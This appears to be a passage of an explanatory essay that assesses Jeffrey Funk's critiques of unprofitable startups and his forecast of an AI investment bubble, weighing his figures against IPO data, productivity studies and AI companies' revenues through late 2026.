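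A changed mix of companies explains more of the fall among all IPOs than among technology IPOs. Biotechnology and drug companies, which often list before they have anything to sell, made up 4% of all IPOs in the 1980s and 24% from 2001 to 2025, but Ritter's technology figures exclude them. The mix of technology companies has changed too, with software and internet companies largely replacing hardware makers. Accounting rules treat much of these companies' spending on programmers and advertising as an immediate cost, but spread the cost of a factory over many years. A fast-growing software company can therefore report a loss where an equally promising manufacturer would report a profit.

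The measure is also a poor guide to what shareholders will earn. Ritter tracked IPOs for three years after their first day of trading, covering those from 1980 to 2023 except 1999 and 2000. Unprofitable technology companies with sales above $100 million beat the market by 11 percentage points, and profitable ones of that size beat it by 16. Smaller technology companies trailed the market even when they were profitable. Funk's broader complaint about returns has better support. Venture-backed technology companies that listed between 1999 and 2023, a period that includes the dot-com crash, trailed the market by about 20 points.

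Ritter's figures stop at 2025. According to Charles Schwab's *Are Initial Public Offerings (IPOs) Worth It?*, several startups worth $100 billion or more went public in 2026. A simple percentage gives each of them the same weight as a company worth a thousandth as much.

### The comparison with Amazon

Funk uses cumulative losses to answer people who defend unprofitable startups by pointing out that Amazon also lost money at first. Amazon's cumulative losses peaked at about $3 billion, and it was profitable by its tenth year. Funk counted 16 American unicorns with cumulative losses above that peak in 2022 and 23 in early 2024. Five of the 23 had lost more than $10 billion: Uber, WeWork, Lyft, the electric vehicle maker Rivian and the telehealth company Teladoc.

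Prices have risen since Amazon's losses peaked, and at the rate of inflation in Ritter's tables, $3 billion in 2003 is worth about $5.2 billion in 2025 dollars. The five largest loss-makers have still lost far more than that, but some of the other 18 would probably drop off the list. Funk's figures for Uber also vary more than they should. He gave its losses as more than $25 billion in February 2021, $22 billion that October in an article with the economist Gary Smith, about $40 billion in a 2023 interview, and "well over $30 billion" for early 2024.

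A large company can also sustain larger losses. Funk partly allowed for this by comparing losses with revenue. He found that 77 listed former unicorns had cumulative losses greater than their annual sales at the end of 2021, a position Amazon had been in only briefly. But *Why Amazon Has No Profits*, on the analyst Benedict Evans's website, explains that Amazon's established businesses could be profitable while newer ones lost money. A single company-wide figure doesn't show how much of a loss comes from spending on expansion and how much from a service that loses money on every sale.

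Cumulative losses show how much a company must earn to recover them, but are less useful for predicting whether it will. In *Today’s Unicorns Have Bigger Cumulative Losses than Amazon*, Funk wrote that the biggest loss-makers might never recover their losses, or might take so long that it would not matter. A year earlier, in *Where Have All the Profitable Startups Gone?* (2020), he had used the example of Tesla, which was still unprofitable after 17 years and had lost twice as much as Amazon. Tesla joined the 100 most valuable American companies that year. Funk attributed its first annual profit to tax and regulatory credits and its share price to hype. By March 2025, Uber, his most frequent example, had also moved in and out of the top 100.

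## How Funk came to write about an AI bubble

Funk's 2019 essay in Issues in Science and Technology already counted AI as part of a speculative bubble. That December he turned to the AI companies in *AI and Economic Productivity* (Funk, 2019), which the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published online and then printed in March 2020. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had made him curious by claiming in 2016 that AI had cut the cooling bill at a Google data center by 40%. Three years later, Funk could find no evidence of important gains at other data centers, and DeepMind's talks with Britain's National Grid about saving electricity had broken down.

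### Forty startups and the moonshots

At the time, the consulting firm PwC expected AI to add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, and another, McKinsey, expected $13 trillion. Funk noticed that McKinsey had extrapolated many of its estimates from the claims of startups, so he looked at what startups were selling. He compiled a list of 40 American AI startups that were worth more than $1 billion or had raised more than $70 million.

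Seventeen of the 40 startups made basic computing tools, including seven in cybersecurity, which Funk regarded as a cost of doing business online rather than a gain in productivity. Another eight startups automated tasks, mostly in offices, and he thought this the most promising use of AI. But three of those eight sold software for sales and marketing, which mainly moves customers from one company to another. Only three startups worked in health care and one on driverless passenger cars. Funk found it hard to believe that any of the 40 would give the American economy a big boost over the next decade. He expected slow improvement, as with spreadsheets and computer-aided design.

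He admitted that this assessment was subjective. Two days later ACM SIGAI, the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group, replied in *AI Revolution or Evolution* (2019) that he made good points but many of his examples did not look like real AI. The objection is fair for part of his article, which discusses household smart meters at length.

Funk's list also included OpenAI. He thought its stated mission of "benefiting all of humanity" was so vague that specific useful products must be many years away. OpenAI released ChatGPT three years later. Sorting startups by their products worked well enough for sales software, but it was little help in judging a research company that had no product yet.

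In May 2021 Funk and Gary Smith, an economics professor at Pomona College in California, published *Why A.I. Moonshots Miss* in Slate, which The Wire later republished. A moonshot is a very ambitious project with little chance of a quick payoff. The article opens with failed predictions, such as the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's in 1970 that a machine would have average human intelligence within eight years. Mind Matters' *Failed Prophecies of the Big "AI Takeover" Come at a Cost* (2021) retold that opening with approval. Funk and Smith also cited the research firm Forrester, which predicted in 2016 that AI would be worth $1.2 trillion in 2020 but reported a market of $17 billion that year.

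They recommended starting small. Transistors went into hearing aids and radios before computers, and solar cells powered satellites long before they powered houses. By the same reasoning, self-driving vehicles should be used in mines and industrial parks before crowded streets.

Later events weakened one of their examples. They quoted a structural biologist who called it "laughable" to say that DeepMind had solved protein folding (working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence) and complained that the company had not shared its code. DeepMind released the code that July, and two of its scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

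### After ChatGPT

Mind Matters News interviewed Funk in 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old. He said there were "no profitable AI startups" and that hardly any startups selling only AI had gone public. The few he could name, such as SoundHound and C3 AI, were losing money. He could not tell how AI was doing inside Google and other large companies, because they did not report it separately. He reasoned that private startups were probably losing money too, because about 90% of the listed companies that had once been unicorns were.

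He also disputed that ChatGPT was new. It used neural networks, programs that learn statistical patterns from data. Decades of Moore's law had made these networks affordable, but the cost of a transistor had stopped falling, so he expected larger models to become very expensive.

That November he was more hopeful, describing himself in *Productivity Increase Will Take Time in the Age of AI* (Mind Matters, 2023) as "optimistic about AI in the long run". He thought coding might benefit most. But he criticized economists for studying single tasks instead of whole processes. A consultant who writes reports faster adds nothing to the economy unless the client becomes more productive. Similarly, a company's gain from AI coding depends more on how well the pieces of software fit together than on how quickly a programmer writes each one. He preferred a study of customer service workers in the Philippines,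 who resolved 14% more issues per hour with AI, because the customer decided whether the problem was solved.

Most of Funk's AI columns appeared in Mind Matters News, a publication of the Discovery Institute's Walter Bradley Center, where he is a fellow. The Discovery Institute is a Seattle think tank best known for promoting intelligent design, the view that living things show evidence of a designer. The center defends what it calls "human exceptionalism", so its readers have reasons to welcome bad news about AI. Funk's case is mostly about revenues and losses, and its strength doesn't depend on where it was published. He came closest to the center's theme in 2021, when he and Smith argued that algorithms fit equations to data they do not understand.

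He has larger audiences elsewhere. He has more than 54,000 followers on LinkedIn, according to Harriman House's author page, and also writes a newsletter. He and Smith wrote columns for the financial news site MarketWatch, and Mind Matters' *AI is booming in every way except in productivity* includes part of one from May 2025. In that column, they recalled that Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern neural networks, said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States has grown since then.

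### The book and the definition

Funk mentioned in the 2023 interview that he was finishing a book on big promises and small results. Harriman House, a publisher of investment books, released *Unicorns, Hype, and Bubbles* (Funk, 2024) in October 2024. The 240-page guide for investors covers startups as well as subjects such as cryptocurrencies, the metaverse, delivery drones and solid-state batteries. According to the publisher, it explains how the economics of modern businesses leads to bubbles and how readers can assess a new technology themselves instead of relying on industry experts. On the publisher's page for the book, Smith, who is Funk's co-author and so not a neutral judge, praised its account of how groupthink, greed and hype lead to bubbles.

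In the 2023 interview, Funk said that optimistic forecasters stop looking once they find a startup, paper or patent for a product, while he asks whether the startup is succeeding and its customers are happy.

These questions are more useful than his definition of a bubble. In *AI*, a 2025 El Podcast interview, he said a bubble forms when people are "putting more money into companies than they're getting out". This describes most new industries for their first several years. A railroad takes investors' money until the trains run, and Amazon would have counted as a bubble until its profits repaid its early losses. The firm in Funk's 1983 model with Ayres would also count, because it sells below cost at first.

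Economists usually judge whether something is a bubble by comparing its price with its long-term fundamentals, and the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is the AI industry in a bubble?* applies this standard to AI. By this standard, a company with heavy losses may be fairly priced, and a very profitable one may be far too expensive. Funk sometimes uses "bubble" in this sense too. In 2026 he twice cited an estimate that the AI bubble was worth $35 trillion, which can only refer to share prices, since nobody has put that much money into AI companies.

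To tell a bubble from ordinary investment, Funk therefore needs reasons to think the returns will never come. He gives four in his argument about generative AI.

### Four reasons for expecting a crash

The first is the size of the spending. On El Podcast, Funk compared OpenAI's revenue with the $115 billion in cash it was projected to burn. In *AI Startups are Measuring their Revenues in Likely Fraudulent Ways* (Mind Matters, 2026), he cited an estimate by the research firm Gartner that AI companies would need nearly $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2029, along with a 10% profit margin on each token, the small piece of text they charge for. He thought they were unlikely to achieve this in time.

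Funk also thinks low prices exaggerate demand. If OpenAI charges less than it costs to run its service, people use the service more, OpenAI needs more computing power, and the companies that sell chips and cloud services report excellent results. He compared this to selling a car at half price. If OpenAI charged the full cost, usage would drop, and so would orders for chips. Suppliers further inflate demand through circular financing, in which a company such as Nvidia invests in an AI developer that then spends the money on Nvidia's chips. In February 2026 he wrote in Mind Matters that Nvidia's revenues would dry up if OpenAI lost its funding.

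His third reason is that language models make errors, known as hallucinations, because they produce text by estimating which words are likely to come next, and the likely words are sometimes false. Funk considers these errors built into the method and expects any replacement for it to be expensive and far off.

Finally, he thinks the useful applications are narrow. He accepts that AI helps with e-mails, simple advertisements and some coding, but sees few gains in manufacturing, construction or health care. In another interview, El Podcast's *Why AI Isn't the Future We Were Sold*, he said that AI made programmers 19% slower because they had to debug its mistakes. The figure matches a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR of 16 experienced programmers using the tools of early 2025. In the same interview, he said that the debate between AI's "boosters" and "doomers" misses the point, since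 most applications are limited and decades away from having a real impact. He was talking about economic effects and did not estimate how dangerous AI might become.

The four reasons depend on one another. If customers found AI valuable enough, they would pay the full price, and that revenue could cover the spending. The amount customers pay, a measure Funk chose himself, is therefore the best single test of his case.

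### The comparison with the dot-com era

Funk and Smith ran that test in a February 2025 column, which Mind Matters' *Funk and Smith at MarketWatch* quotes at length. They estimated that AI companies had revenue of $10 billion to $30 billion in 2024. For 2000, they counted about $850 billion in payments by internet subscribers and $500 billion in e-commerce, both in 2024 dollars, plus sales of 134 million personal computers. They concluded that AI revenue was 50 times smaller.

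The published column puts the computers at $1.2 billion, or about $9 each, which must be a mistake. At $1,200 each, they would total about $160 billion, bringing the overall figure to the $1.5 trillion that Funk later gave on El Podcast. That figure is 50 to 150 times his estimate for AI.

The dot-com total is probably too high. Roughly 400 million people were online in 2000, so $850 billion is more than $2,000 per person, several times the price of a dial-up subscription. E-commerce revenue also includes the full price of books and clothes that people would otherwise have bought in shops. But the gap in early 2025 was too wide for these corrections to close, and Funk was right that the dot-com boom had far more paying customers than the AI boom.

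Since then the gap has narrowed quickly. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, Fortune reported that November, citing a securities filing. That quarter's revenue alone exceeded the low end of Funk's estimate for the whole industry in 2024. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. Using Funk's figure for 2000, that makes the gap 15-fold instead of 50-fold.

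Funk distrusts annualized revenue, which startups calculate by multiplying one month's sales by twelve. In his May 2026 column, he objected that companies may count free trials or features they have not yet built, and he called such practices likely fraudulent. He also thought joint ventures between AI companies and private equity firms looked "fishy", because the AI companies might in effect be paying customers to buy their software. He cited no finding of fraud against an AI developer to support these allegations, and the convicted founders he listed, such as Elizabeth Holmes of the blood-testing company Theranos, ran other kinds of startups. His objection to annualized figures is reasonable, but it does not apply to Anthropic's $17 billion, which is revenue for a completed quarter.

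### What AI can do by late 2026

AI's abilities have advanced much further than Funk expected. AI agents now often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and the newsletter Understanding AI reported it in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

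The proof is also relevant to Funk's point about hallucinations. Alpöge published it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step and rejects false ones. Language models still make things up, but this does much less harm where a machine can test the result, as in mathematics and much of programming. It remains a serious problem in medicine and law, where a person has to check the answer.

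Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little. Professional-grade forecasters and the public were furthest off. Company leaders, whose predictions Funk trusts least, were only slightly too optimistic. For most of his career, Funk could point to AI forecasts that were years too early, but over this period the usual error was underestimation.

Funk was more accurate about productivity. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. This is very close to Funk's warning in November 2023 that writing code faster is not the same as producing more software that customers want. The study does not support his later claim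 that AI slows programmers down, since a 30% increase in releases is a large gain for any tool.

In his June 2026 column *AI and the extraordinary claims made without extraordinary evidence* (Mind Matters), Funk cited a survey that supports the same conclusion. Two-thirds of ordinary staff said AI saved them less than two hours a week or no time at all, while more than 40% of executives said it saved them more than eight hours. He thinks executives overrate AI because they are too far from the work to see how much of it people still have to do.

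### What investors may get back

Funk's claim is about investors, who can lose money even when a technology succeeds. The evidence from Anthropic on this is mixed. The company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter after an operating profit in the second, and its quarter-over-quarter revenue growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%. It also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Those commitments make sense only if the company keeps growing fast for years. In *The AI Boom Is Impressive. Can It Last?* (Lorica, 2026), Ben Lorica and the investor Evangelos Simoudis discussed the company's filing and saw improving economics, but also a dependence on coding and growing competition from models that anyone can download.

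The same accounts weaken Funk's argument about prices. In June he repeated a claim that OpenAI lost $1.69 for every dollar of revenue and that Anthropic's losses were similar, although a month earlier he had written that Anthropic's were smaller. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was about three cents per dollar of revenue. Its net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares). A company that nearly covers its operating costs cannot be selling its product at close to half price unless its suppliers are undercharging it. Anthropic blamed its loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

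Funk had also predicted that demand would fall sharply once prices reflected costs, and part of this has happened. He reported in June that AI companies were raising prices and that large customers were cutting back on wasteful use. By November, according to *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026), many customers had set tighter spending limits or moved some work to cheaper Chinese models. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?* (2026), added that the Chinese models had forced price wars and that OpenAI had put off its IPO until 2027. Yet Anthropic's sales grew by nearly half in one quarter.

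Timing has been the weakest part of Funk's forecast. His author page on Mind Matters News lists columns up to about early 2025. One, on a claim that AI would matter as much as fire, includes the line "The AI bubble is going to pop." Another was about whether Anthropic's talks to raise money at a $60 billion valuation were a sign of success or desperation. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at about $1.5 trillion, 25 times that valuation, so investors in that earlier round have large paper gains, even allowing for the new shares issued since.

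People who buy now face different odds. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation was about 22 times its annual sales at the third-quarter rate, and Landymore reported that its shares fell 12% in one day that week. Gary Gensler, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, called AI "already a bubble". The economist Jared Bernstein told Paul Krugman, in *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), that it was "probably a bubble" but that AI was also likely to raise productivity significantly and perhaps transform it. Krugman was unsure.

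Funk has not withdrawn his prediction, but he has become less definite about when it will come true. He ends his June column by asking whether the bubble will pop or whether the pullback by customers is "another false alarm".
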